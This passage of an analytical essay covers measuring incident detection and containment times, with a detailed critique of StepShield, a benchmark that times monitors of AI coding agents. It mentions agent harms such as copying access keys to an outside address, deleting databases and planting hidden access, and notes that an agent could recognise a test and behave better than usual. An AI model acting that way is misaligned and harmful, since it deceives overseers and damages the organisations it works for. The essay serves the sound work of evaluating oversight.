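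Large samples also overcome the statistical objection. *DrP* (2025), a study of Meta's platform for automating incident investigations, compares thousands of incidents and finds that average resolution times are lower for teams using the platform. With that many incidents, the difference is less likely to be due to luck. However, engineers may be more likely to have an automated investigation ready for familiar problems, which would be quicker to fix anyway. To keep severity comparable, the study includes only incidents that were formally reviewed afterwards, but these can still differ in how hard they are to solve.

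A security team that handles 7,000 alerts a month could measure a 10% improvement in its average handling time. That average is useful for deciding how many analysts to hire, but it barely reflects how the team handles rare, serious incidents. Suppose 6,796 of 6,800 alerts are trivial and take ten minutes each, and the other four are serious and take five hours each. If the team takes twice as long on the serious ones, the overall average rises by about 11 seconds.

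### A few serious agent incidents a year

Suppose a company's AI agents cause four serious incidents a year, and the natural logarithms of the containment times have a standard deviation of 1.5. Even if nothing changes, the average containment time will at least double or halve in more than half of year-to-year comparisons. If the company compares the average logarithms instead, containment times would have to fall by about 88%, for example from five hours to 36 minutes, before the difference reached two standard errors.

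Running more agents doesn't necessarily make the average incident duration more informative. If many copies of an agent fail together and an engineer stops them all at once, their nearly identical times provide little more information about the company's response than a single time would. These incidents aren't independent, as the formulas assume they are.

A threshold isn't much better than an average with so few incidents. A company that contains 80% of serious incidents in time has a 41% chance of a perfect record over four incidents, and one that contains only 50% still has a 6% chance.

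Even four incidents can give a rough estimate of typical containment time. If their geometric mean is 40 minutes, the typical time is probably between 9 minutes and three hours. That is far too wide a range for a yearly target, but it is enough to distinguish a company that responds within the hour from one that takes weeks. The estimate covers only incidents the company found.

With so few cases, the company can study each one in detail and report its times alongside the harm done. Nash recommends something similar instead of MTTR. She suggests recording how many people and teams an incident involved, and studying near misses. For an agent, a near miss could be a permission check stopping it from deleting live data. Nash admits that deciding what counts as a near miss may be as hard as defining MTTR. But near misses would still give the company more cases to learn from. Only more incidents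 can provide more data for the average itself, as Nash says, so a company that wants a larger sample without more real harm has to stage incidents.

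## The case for measuring speed on planted incidents

An organisation that plants its own incidents knows when each one began and, just as importantly, how many there were to find. Suppose testers plant nine incidents and the security team finds five of them, after 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 minutes. The median of those five times is 4 minutes. If the testers also count the four missed incidents as taking longer than 20 minutes, the median for all nine is 20 minutes. If the team had missed five of the nine, there would be no median to report, which is appropriate when a team misses most incidents. With real incidents, an organisation can at best estimate the total, for example by comparing overlapping sources.

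Planting incidents also makes up for the shortage of real ones. Four real incidents with a typical containment time of 40 minutes are consistent with a true typical time anywhere from 9 minutes to three hours. Fifty planted incidents with the same typical time and spread would narrow that range to between 26 minutes and about an hour.

### Fake attacks and fake bombs

A security operations centre is the team and tools that watch an organisation's network for attacks. For *SAIBERSOC* (2020), Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues built software that tests such a centre with fake attacks. They took the idea from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, where physicists also have to check a detector without knowing how many real events occur.

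The software keeps a library of recorded network traffic from single stages of an attack, such as scanning for a way in or exploiting a flaw. It joins these recordings into a complete attack, changes the addresses to match the organisation's network, and replays the result into the traffic that the centre monitors. Afterwards it compares the analysts' reports with the known details of the attack.

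To test whether this could detect a small change in how a centre works, Rosso and colleagues had 124 students, in 63 groups, act as analysts for 50 minutes on a university's real monitoring system. They injected two attacks into recorded traffic. One imitated the Mirai botnet and raised several high-priority alerts, while the other exploited a flaw in a mail server and raised just one. Thirty-two groups worked with the default alert rules. The other 31 got fewer alerts because the researchers had switched off 2,753 rules, about matters such as chat software, that neither attack would have triggered.

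With the quieter rules, 17 of 31 groups (55%) found the mail server attack, about double the share under the default rules (9 of 32, or 28%). Rosso and colleagues describe this as a threefold increase in likelihood, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The difference for the Mirai attack was small enough to be due to chance. Response times alone would have hidden the large effect on the mail server attack, because the 23 groups that missed it under the default rules had no response time to report.

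The experiment measured what the groups found, not how fast, although the software could also be used for timing. Unlike real analysts, the students knew that at least one attack was coming, which made their task easier in that respect. They could file up to five reports with no penalty for wrong ones, and 114 of their 162 reports concerned neither attack. The groups with the quieter rules filed slightly more of these, so some of their advantage may have come from reporting more freely.

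Many airports plant test cases during live baggage screening. Software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns straight away whether they caught it. Screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images on average (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports under EU rules, a screener who scores below the minimum has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work. The United States also sets a secret monthly target, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from GAO, the US Congress's auditors. But GAO found that software problems had kept some airports from sending in their results, so the national data were incomplete.

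US screeners also face a harder kind of test, in which someone tries to smuggle a real threat item through a working checkpoint. This tests the scanners and procedures as well as the screener. After government inspectors ran covert tests in spring 2015, the Transportation Security Administration retrained its screeners nationwide. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a psychology paper, cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure and the 88% hit rate come from different kinds of test, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much easier inserted images are to catch. It is still a good reason not to assume that a screener who catches 88% of test images would catch 88% of real bombs.

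### How StepShield times a monitor

Felicia and colleagues apply the same approach to monitors of AI agents and record when each detection happens. Their benchmark, StepShield, contains 9,429 trajectories of agents doing coding work. Of these, 1,278 are for developing monitors, 7,935 form a large test set, and 216 were held out for the main results.

They began with 127 incident patterns. Some came from agents they had watched at work, including one that copied access keys to an outside address during a routine data migration. Others came from public databases of attack techniques, software flaws and AI failures. The patterns fall into six categories: data theft, gaining unauthorised permissions, hijacking computing resources, supply chain attacks (such as adding malicious code to a project), destructive actions, and setting up hidden access for later.

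GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote the trajectories in pairs. The agent has the same task in both trajectories of a pair, but it does the task faithfully in one and does something harmful at a step chosen in advance in the other. The trajectories run from 3 to 20 steps. Because the prompt specified the harmful step, the researchers knew when every incident began before anyone looked for it.

As a check, another model instance tried to find the harmful step, and people with a security background reviewed the results. Felicia and colleagues state in the main text that experts reviewed every trajectory, but in the appendix they describe four authors reviewing only the cases where the models disagreed and a 20% sample of the rest. The reviewers agreed well on where the harm began (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most of the labels, though, seem to depend on one model having followed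 its instructions and another not having disagreed.

The held-out set has 108 harmful and 108 harmless trajectories, based on incident patterns that the researchers hadn't used in developing the monitors. A monitor reads one step at a time, before the agent executes it, and cannot look ahead. With s_r again as the first harmful step and s_d as the first flagged one, the Early Intervention Rate (EIR) is

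EIR = (harmful trajectories with s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3) / (harmful trajectories flagged at any step)

The Intervention Gap (IG) is the average delay in steps:

IG = average of (s_d − s_r) over the harmful trajectories that the monitor flagged

A flag raised before the harmful step earns no credit in the EIR and makes the IG more negative.

Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors. The pattern matcher searches each step for 847 text patterns associated with attacks. The constraint checker enforces 23 kinds of rule, such as a ban on writing files outside a given folder. The AI judge is GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which reads each step along with the five before it. The hybrid runs the pattern matcher first and sends only the uncertain steps to the AI judge.

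| Monitor | EIR | Recall | Joint early-detection rate | IG (steps) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.89 | 95.4% | 0.85 | −0.4 | 5.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.40 | 75.9% | 0.30 | −2.7 | 44.4% |
| Pattern matcher | 0.23 | 86.1% | 0.20 | −5.0 | 77.8% |
| Constraint checker | 0.08 | 24.1% | 0.02 | −5.3 | 25.0% |

The AI judge flagged 103 of the 108 harmful trajectories, a recall of 0.954, and flagged 92 of those 103 early enough, an EIR of 0.89. Multiplying the two gives a joint early-detection rate of 0.85.

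The joint rate is the figure to compare, because the EIR leaves out every incident the monitor missed. A monitor that flagged only one of 108 harmful trajectories, but flagged it on time, would have an EIR of 1.00. The EIR can also mislead in a realistic choice between two good monitors. When Felicia and colleagues ran the judge on OpenAI's o4-mini, the EIR rose from 0.89 to 0.97, but recall fell to 88%, so the joint rate was still 0.85. Someone comparing EIRs would conclude that o4-mini prevents more harm, although both versions catch the same share of incidents in time. The better argument for o4-mini is its false-positive rate of 0.9%.

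The IG is even less useful on its own, because early and late flags cancel out. A monitor that is five steps early half the time and five steps late the other half has a perfect average gap of zero. The judge's median gap was exactly zero, but its average was −0.4 because 7% of its detections came too early, typically by four steps. The negative average could be misread as showing that the judge typically fires just before the harm.

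### Whether the rule-based monitors are slow

Felicia and colleagues conclude that monitors based on text patterns are unsuited to real-time oversight because their timing is no better than chance. The pattern matcher scored an EIR of 0.23, while picking a step at random would have scored 0.24.

The held-out results point to a different problem, false alarms. The pattern matcher flagged 78% of the harmless trajectories, as well as 86% of the harmful ones. It was rarely late. More than three-quarters of its alerts on harmful trajectories came before anything harmful had happened, and with an EIR of 0.23, nearly all of the others must have come within three steps of the harm.

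This looks like a timing problem because the scoring counts only the first flag on a trajectory. If the pattern matcher flags a harmless command at step 2 and the agent deletes a database at step 7, a second flag at step 7 isn't counted. This is the right way to score a monitor that shuts the agent down at the first alert, although shutting down a harmless agent has its own drawbacks. But if a person can dismiss the first alert and let the agent continue, the second flag could still prevent the deletion, and the joint rate of 0.20 may be too low.

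The researchers also ran most of their follow-up experiments on a larger set of 1,278 trajectories, which supports their conclusion better. The pattern matcher flagged only 18.6% of the harmless trajectories in this set, but its EIR was still just 0.26. Allowing ten steps instead of three raised the EIR to 0.58, so about a third of the matcher's detections came between four and ten steps after the harm began, which means it really was slow on these cases.

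Three steps is also too generous a window for some kinds of harm. The judge had a perfect EIR for destructive actions, but a flag three steps after an agent deletes a database counts towards it, and by then only a backup can restore the data. For gaining unauthorised permissions, where the judge's EIR was lowest at 0.72, three steps might be soon enough to prevent most of the damage. On the larger set, the judge's EIR rose from 0.34 with a window of one step to 0.59 with three and 0.91 with ten. A better benchmark would set the window separately for each kind of incident, based on how quickly the harm becomes permanent.

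### How much the score depends on the test

The AI judge did far worse on the larger set than on the held-out one. Its recall fell from 95% to 62%, its false-positive rate rose from 5.6% to 36.4%, and its joint early-detection rate fell from 0.85 to 0.37. Felicia and colleagues explain that the harmless trajectories in the larger set came from the same templates they had used to develop the detection patterns, which made those cases unusually hard for the judge and easy for the pattern matcher. That could account for the extra false alarms, but it doesn't explain why the judge also missed more of the harmful trajectories.

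The researchers treat the held-out figures as the unbiased ones, which is normally right because nobody used those cases during development. But the same team produced both sets with the same method. If a joint rate can fall by more than half between them, it could also change a lot between either set and a company's real agents.

The trajectories are another reason for caution, because models wrote them on instruction, and Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that they are cleaner than real production logs. A model told to do something harmful at step 6 may do it more abruptly than an agent that drifts into harm by misunderstanding its task. The trajectories are also short. On the larger set, the judge's EIR was 0.71 for trajectories of 3 to 8 steps but 0.47 for those of 15 to 20. Part of this drop occurs because a short trajectory has few steps left once the harm begins, so almost any flag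 after that point counts as early. Still, an agent that works for hours takes far more than 20 steps, and the benchmark does not test how well a monitor would follow it.

The comparison between monitors still has value, since the judge had the highest EIR of the four on both sets. Rosso and colleagues similarly recommend injected attacks mainly for comparing a centre's performance before and after a change. Planted incidents are more useful for comparing two arrangements than for predicting how many real incidents either would catch.

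### How many alerts would be right

Half the held-out trajectories are harmful, which real agents' work presumably is not. The share of a monitor's alerts that are right depends on how common harm is. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the share of runs that are harmful, then

share of alerts that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Felicia and colleagues calculate this using the share of harmful runs in their large test set, 8.1%, and find that about 60% of the judge's alerts would be right. They call 8.1% conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates between 24% and 82%, but those benchmarks deliberately put agents in situations where they are likely to do harm. Even 8.1% is probably too high for agents in real use, because a company whose agents did something harmful in one run out of twelve would likely stop using them.

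If one run in a thousand were harmful, the judge would flag about 95 of the 100 harmful runs in every 100,000, along with about 5,600 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right. At ten minutes an alert, a team would spend around 950 hours checking alerts to find the 95 harmful runs.

| Share of runs that are harmful | Alerts that are right, using the held-out scores | Alerts that are right, using the larger set's scores |
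|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% | 13% |
| 1% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

If one run in a thousand is harmful, a monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alerts to be right. The held-out set is too small to show whether any monitor achieves that. The o4-mini version of the judge raised one false alarm in 108 harmless trajectories, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 5%. At that rate of harmful runs, between 2% and 80% of its alerts would be right. Testers would need about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

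So an organisation that plants incidents should test its monitor on plenty of ordinary work too.

### Whether planted incidents resemble real ones

Test cases can be easier than real ones because their makers don't think like attackers, or because the software used to make them leaves visible traces. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images from the airport where they worked. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario. Screeners interviewed beforehand gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. By the screeners' ratings, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems.

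Screeners who recognise a fake can score well by looking for fakes. The unrealistic images were probably also easier. In images of bags, the screeners reported fewer faults and unrealistic scenarios when the bag was cluttered or other objects covered the weapon, both of which make weapons harder to find.

When the software inserted a threat among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had a problem, compared with 8% when it inserted the threat into a bag. An airport could therefore avoid most of the bad images by inserting threats only into bags, but it would then learn little about how well its screeners check trays.

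It is better to plant real incidents than invented ones. A study of breast cancer screening, described below, used scans of real cancers, including some scans that radiologists had passed as normal a year or two before the cancer was found. A company could likewise replay old trajectories from its own agents, including incidents it discovered late. These would still leave out incidents nobody has found, but they would be as subtle as some real incidents.

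Another worry is that an agent might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. How much this matters depends on what the test is for. StepShield's trajectories are finished before the monitor reads them, so the agent can't change its behaviour in response to the test. Such a test can measure how quickly a monitor notices harm, but not how often agents cause it. To measure that, testers would have to put live agents into realistic situations, and an agent that recognised the test and behaved better would make the results look too good. Even with finished trajectories, an AI judge, like an airport screener, might pick up on features that only planted cases have.

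### When reviewers rarely see a real incident

Felicia and colleagues compared their monitors with three security engineers, who read 100 trajectories and marked the first suspicious step in each. The engineers' joint verdict had an EIR of 0.92, slightly better than the AI judge's. But all 100 trajectories were harmful, and even experts are much worse at finding something when it is rare than when it is common.

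The best evidence comes from medicine. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the scans over nine months, so that the share of scans showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported noticing that a scan had been planted. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, half of which showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

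Besides the number of cancers, those two settings also differed in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in an experiment, and no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, which seems reasonable.

People may miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed a huge number of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players of a game aren't professional screeners, and the rarest items may have been harder to see for other reasons.

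Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other objects. The shift tended to be larger in small studies, so the true figure may be lower. Expertise made no detectable difference. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed more of the misses to inattention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time.

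An AI judge that reads each trajectory separately doesn't get used to finding nothing, but the people who read its alerts do. If one run in a thousand is harmful, under 2% of the alerts in their queue are real, which makes real alerts about as rare as cancers were in the scans where the radiologists missed 30% of them. Reading an alert isn't the same as reading a scan, but if the reviewers also missed 30% of the real alerts, the judge's joint early-detection rate of 0.85 would fall to about 0.60 for the whole system. The system would reach 0.60 only if they read each alert immediately, because StepShield stops timing when the monitor raises a flag.

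It is therefore better to plant incidents in the live stream of agents' work and measure the time until a person understands the alert or stops the agent. The planted incidents have to be rare, as they were in the hospital. If half the alerts on a test day were real, the test would measure how well reviewers do when they expect trouble, which could be much better than on an ordinary day. But when planted incidents are rare, it takes a long time to collect a useful sample.

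Some organisations might prefer to plant incidents often to keep their reviewers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary searches. When the researchers added 50 more searches with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches. They also took about 8% longer to decide that no T was there.

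A further experiment suggested that the extra targets helped by making the target seem more common, rather than through the feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search goes with a larger shift towards reporting nothing, probably because the feedback is usually that there was nothing to find. Analysts who investigate alerts get much the same message all day. Extra targets may not be the best remedy, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

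Becker and colleagues also had people search for two targets, a T and an O, and varied how often each appeared among the planted ones. The benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one, and eye tracking showed that people had begun to look towards shapes resembling the target they saw most often. A security team that regularly gets planted database deletions could therefore become quicker at spotting deletions without improving at spotting stolen data, and its score on the plants would overstate how well it handles other incidents. Varying the type of incident between tests would reduce this problem, as would keeping some types back for occasional surprise tests.

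## Incidents that are never found

Because a company's average time to detect covers only the incidents it found, the average can get worse when the security team gets better.

Suppose a company's agents cause 100 incidents in a year, 30 of which are easy to spot. The team finds those 30 after two days on average and misses the other 70. The company then buys a better monitor. The next year's 100 incidents are of the same kinds, and this time the team finds the 30 easy ones just as quickly, along with 65 harder ones that take 13.7 days on average. The mean time to detect is now

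(30 × 2 + 65 × 13.7) / 95 ≈ 10 days

The reported mean has risen from 2 days to 10, although missed incidents have fallen from 70 to 5 and the team is no slower at anything. Concluding from the two means that the new monitor was a mistake would be survivorship bias, the error of judging all incidents by those that somebody found. A median would mislead in the same way, because most of the incidents found in the second year are harder ones. Similarly, the rise in Mandiant's median dwell time from 11 days to 14 couldn't by itself show whether defenders had become slower or had found more of the long intrusions.

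The rise in detections from 30 to 95 may reflect better detection, but it could also mean that the agents had become three times as harmful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, encounters the same problem with the violations that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, because companies that invest more in detection find more of them. Better detection can make both figures look worse. If the team sorts its incidents by type, it can at least see that the easy ones took two days in both years.

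### Right truncation and censoring

Some undetected incidents will come to light later, and epidemiologists have worked out how these affect an average. They often have to measure delays, such as the time between infection and first symptoms, while an outbreak is still going on. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) defines right truncation as the inability to observe intervals longer than some threshold. If someone caught a disease five days ago and will take ten days to fall ill, doctors don't know about the case yet. Of the people infected that day, they know only about those who fell ill within five days.

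Detection times have the same problem. If a company compiles its figures on 31 December, they can include an incident that began on 1 December only if somebody found it within 30 days. Incidents that take longer to find are missing from the figures, and the company can't tell how many there are because nobody knows about them yet.

Censoring is easier to deal with. A time is censored if the company knows about the incident but doesn't know exactly how long it took. Suppose the team detects an incident on 20 December and still hasn't contained it on 31 December. The time to contain is right-censored because the company knows only that it will be at least 11 days. Standard statistical methods, such as Kaplan-Meier, can include unfinished cases for as long as they have lasted so far.

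The company can use these tools for time to contain because it can enter an uncontained incident as "at least 30 days and counting". It can't do this for an incident it hasn't detected, so detection times are harder to correct than containment times. The company loses this advantage if it counts only incidents it has finished containing. Charniga and colleagues point out that leaving out right-censored cases is equivalent to truncating the data and makes the average too short.

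### How growth shortens the average

Truncation distorts detection times most when incidents are becoming more common, because a larger share of them are recent. Suppose half of a company's incidents take 2 days to detect and the other half take 200, so the true mean is 101 days. If incidents double every 90 days, the slow ones that the team discovers today began 200 days ago, when incidents were about a fifth as common as now. They make up 18% of today's discoveries instead of half, so the mean delay among those discoveries is 37 days.

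The same reasoning works for any mixture of delays. Let f(d) be the true distribution of delays, and let the number of new incidents per day grow at rate r, so that it is proportional to e^(rt) on day t. An incident that the team finds today after a delay of d days began when the daily number was e^(−rd) times what it is now. The delays that the team observes therefore follow f(d)e^(−rd), which has to be divided by its total to make the probabilities add up to 1:

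g(d) = f(d)e^(−rd) / ∫ f(u)e^(−ru) du

In *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*, Park, Sun and colleagues (2020) derive this for epidemics and show that the observed mean is always shorter than the true mean when r is above zero.

The formula is especially simple if the delays are exponential, which means that an undetected incident has the same chance of being found on any day, however long it has already lasted. With a true mean of 1/λ, f(d) is λe^(−λd). Multiplying by e^(−rd) gives λe^(−(λ + r)d), which is again exponential once it is rescaled, but with a mean of

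1 / (λ + r)

If the true mean is 60 days, λ is 1/60, or 0.0167. If incidents double every 90 days, r is ln 2 / 90, or 0.0077. The observed mean is 1/(λ + r), or about 41 days. If a company's incidents had been steady and then began to grow at this rate, its observed mean time to detect would eventually fall by nearly a third without any improvement in detection.

The integral in the formula for g(d) is useful too, because it gives the share of all incidents so far that somebody has found. For exponential delays this is λ/(λ + r). With incidents doubling every 90 days:

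| True mean delay | Observed mean delay | Share of incidents so far that somebody has found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | more than 99.9% |
| 7 days | 6.6 days | 95% |
| 60 days | 41 days | 68% |
| 200 days | 79 days | 39% |

Growth matters for harm that surfaces slowly, such as when an agent copies customer data to the wrong place or adds subtle faults to a company's code. It makes almost no difference to incidents that people notice within the hour, such as a deleted database.

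Such incidents could easily double in a few months at a company that is quickly expanding its use of agents, even if the agents are becoming safer. For example, if the number of tasks doubles every 60 days and the share that go wrong halves every 180 days, the number of incidents still doubles every 90 days.

The bias reverses when incidents decline. If incidents halved every 90 days instead, the same delays, which average 60 days, would have an observed mean of about 112 days, because older incidents would make up a larger share of discoveries. So a company that made its agents safer could report that it had become much slower at detecting incidents.

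Biases like this have been large enough to matter in real outbreaks. Park and colleagues re-examined early COVID-19 data from China outside Hubei province and found that earlier estimates of how many people each patient infected were too low by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6. For Ebola, Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018) put the possible underestimate at up to 20% in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, and identified the epidemic's growth as one of the two main causes.

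Pung, Russell and Kucharski (2024), in *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology*, discuss a comparison closer to the one a company would make. Researchers wanted to know whether new COVID-19 variants passed from person to person more quickly than old ones. But the intervals between linked cases look shorter while an outbreak is growing exponentially, so a variant can seem faster partly because its cases are increasing. A company that installs a new monitor while its use of agents is growing quickly would have the same difficulty telling how much the monitor had helped.

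### When the logs have gone

Investigators who find a long intrusion may still be unable to tell when it began. This happened with BRICKSTORM, the backdoor behind the intrusions that lasted 393 days on average. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that intruders with suspected links to China put it on network appliances that can't run the usual detection software. Security teams often don't monitor such appliances or include them in central logs. In many cases, the victim's logs didn't go back far enough to show the original break-in.

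The intruders also covered their tracks. They deleted an account soon after using it to install the backdoor, and in several cases they removed the backdoor itself, which investigators then found only in old backups. If investigators date an intrusion from the earliest surviving trace, it may have started earlier, so the recorded dwell time is a minimum.

The 393-day average is also right-truncated, because it covers only the victims who had found out by September 2025. Google warned that month that companies might keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years, as Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports.

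Containment times can be wrong for a similar reason. Yoder and colleagues describe one copy of the backdoor that the intruders installed after the victim had started investigating, and set to stay silent until a date months later. If the victim had declared the intrusion contained during those months, its recorded containment time would have been far too short.

An organisation's rules for handling missing logs can change its average detection time more than an improvement in detection would. The five intrusions described earlier took 2, 4, 5, 9 and 400 days to find, a mean of 84 days. If the organisation keeps the usual 90 days of logs and dates the longest intrusion from its oldest surviving entry, that intrusion counts as 90 days and the mean is 22. If it leaves the intrusion out because nobody knows the start date, the mean is 5. An organisation that started keeping its logs for two years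 could therefore see its mean rise from 5 or 22 days to 84 only because its records had improved.

A company that deletes its AI agents' trajectories after 30 days can't use them to show that an incident went unnoticed for longer, or to carry out a useful look-back review (a search of old records for incidents missed at the time) beyond that period. Keeping trajectories costs money and may raise privacy concerns, but a company that wants to know whether some incidents last a year has to keep at least a year of records.

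### Undetected and unreported breaches

A breach can be missing from public data because nobody detected it or because the organisation detected it but didn't disclose it. An organisation's own time to detect leaves out only undetected breaches, while an average based on public reports also leaves out the undisclosed ones. Those undisclosed breaches didn't necessarily take longer to find than the reported ones.

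Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, tried to estimate how many US breaches the public never hears about. They picture breaches as an iceberg with four levels. From top to bottom, these are breaches that become public, breaches that the organisation tells customers about but that become no more widely known, breaches that it detects but tells nobody about, and breaches that it never detects.

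States have different laws on disclosing breaches. A study of 1,502 publicly known breaches from 2014 and 2015 compared the number per organisation across states, allowing for differences between sectors. States whose attorneys general published the notification letters had 43% more publicly known breaches. States that required organisations to inform credit agencies had 34% more. States that let organisations stay silent if they judged harm to customers unlikely had 21% fewer.

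If every state had had the two stricter rules and no such exemption, the model predicts that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015, which is 483 (62%) more than the 781 that did. The estimate depends on organisations in the same sector being equally likely to suffer a breach in every state. The data list each breach under the state where the company has its headquarters, which may not be the state whose law applied.

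Organisations had detected all 483 of those breaches. The method can't count undetected ones, because a disclosure law has no effect on a breach that nobody knows about. Bisogni and colleagues did find a possible sign of undetected breaches in retail and other general businesses, which had the fewest known breaches per firm. Hacking made up an unusually large share of those known breaches, while accidental disclosures, such as emails to the wrong person, were 43% rarer than expected. The researchers suggest that these businesses might not notice their own mistakes. But businesses might also notice accidents and not report them, so this is weak evidence about detection.

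The study also shows why finding more kinds of breach can raise the average detection time. News of insider breaches took about five times as long to reach the people affected as news of accidental disclosures, and news of hacking took 71% longer. These times include the wait between discovery and notification, but an organisation that started catching dishonest employees would probably still report slower detection than one that caught only misdirected emails.

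Even when organisations report a breach, the report often lacks the dates needed to calculate how long detection took. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (Xu and Nguyen, 2022) covers 2,123 breach reports that organisations sent to California's attorney general between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 37% lacked the date of the breach or the date of discovery. Among the rest, the mean detection time was 102 days, the median was 20 days, and the longest was 3,140 days, or more than eight years.

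Xu and Nguyen filled in the missing times with a statistical model. If a report gave the date of the breach but not of its discovery, they estimated the detection time from the time the organisation took to report the breach. This seems reasonable, since slow detection and slow reporting tend to occur together. When the date of the breach itself was missing, they had to draw both times from the general pattern. This assumes that these breaches resembled the others, which may be wrong, especially if the date is missing because the breach began before the surviving logs. If the reports with missing times had taken twice as long on average as the rest, the overall mean would be 139 days instead of 102.

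The gaps are even larger in the public database that Farhang and Grossklags searched, which uses a standard format called VERIS. Their average discovery time of 198 days comes from only 150 incidents, or 8% of those that involved hacking or malware. Another 175 entries had only a unit of time, such as "months", without a number. One of the 150 incidents had a six-year delay, which Farhang and Grossklags suspect is a dating error.

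Only 23% of those 150 incidents were discovered within 20 days, compared with about half of the California breaches with known times. The difference is probably partly because the California reports weren't limited to hacking and malware. But it also shows how much an average can depend on which incidents are recorded in a database with their dates.

Public records of AI incidents can miss cases for more reasons. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If each of these six filters let through 80% of the incidents that reached it, only about 26% would end up in the database.

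Dramatic incidents with an obvious link to AI are much more likely to become known than others. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI misbehaviour in posts on the social network X, has the same bias. Developers may be unable to share what happened at work, and less technical users may not recognise that something is worth reporting. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can tell by how much without the AI developers' internal monitoring data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, also warns against using its counts to estimate how common failures are, partly because its largest block of entries comes from a single research site.

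### Grouping incidents by when they began

Most security reports group incidents by the year they were discovered or investigated. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by when they began and following them forward, so that growth in the number of cases doesn't change the mix of short and long delays. The most recent groups are still truncated, so the organisation has to revise its old figures as it discovers more incidents.

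Suppose that by early April a company has found 20 of the incidents that began between January and March, after 12 days on average. By December it has found another 12 from the same months, after 150 days on average, which raises the mean for those months to 64 days. If the company never revises the April figure, its records will keep showing a mean of 12 days. If it compares the revised figure with the first figure for October to December, it will wrongly seem to have become much faster at finding incidents.

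The company could make quarters comparable by allowing each the same amount of time for detection. It could report how many incidents it found within 30 days of onset, and publish the number 30 days after the quarter ends. This would have shown the improvement at the company that went from 30 detections to 95, because the number found within 30 days would have risen. A rise could also be due to more incidents, so the company would still need a rough estimate of how many occurred in total.

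A team can also correct recent figures without waiting. If true delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days, the team will have found only 39% of the incidents that began 30 days ago, so it can estimate the total by multiplying the number found by about 2.5. In practice, the team doesn't know the true delays and has to estimate them from the same incomplete data. Charniga and colleagues warn that the method they recommend performs poorly when growth is very fast and delays are long, which is when the correction matters most.

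Insurers have long faced a version of this problem, because they must set money aside for claims that have arisen but nobody has submitted yet. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, apply the insurers' approach to breaches reported in eight US states. They group the breaches by the quarter in which they occurred and count the reports that arrive in each later quarter. Older groups are nearly complete, so they show what share of reports usually arrives by a given time. If 60% normally arrive within six months and a recent quarter has produced 90 reports after six months, the estimated total is 150, with 60 still to come.

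That estimate fails if delays change. If only 50% of reports now arrive within six months, the same 90 reports imply a total of 180. Avanzi and colleagues found that reporting delays were getting longer and allowed for this in their model. After the correction, the number of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and rose afterwards. The longer delays might mean that organisations had become slower, or that they had begun to discover old breaches they would once have missed.

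These corrections all use past detection delays to estimate how many detections are still to come, so they don't cover incidents that nobody will ever find.

### Estimating how many were missed

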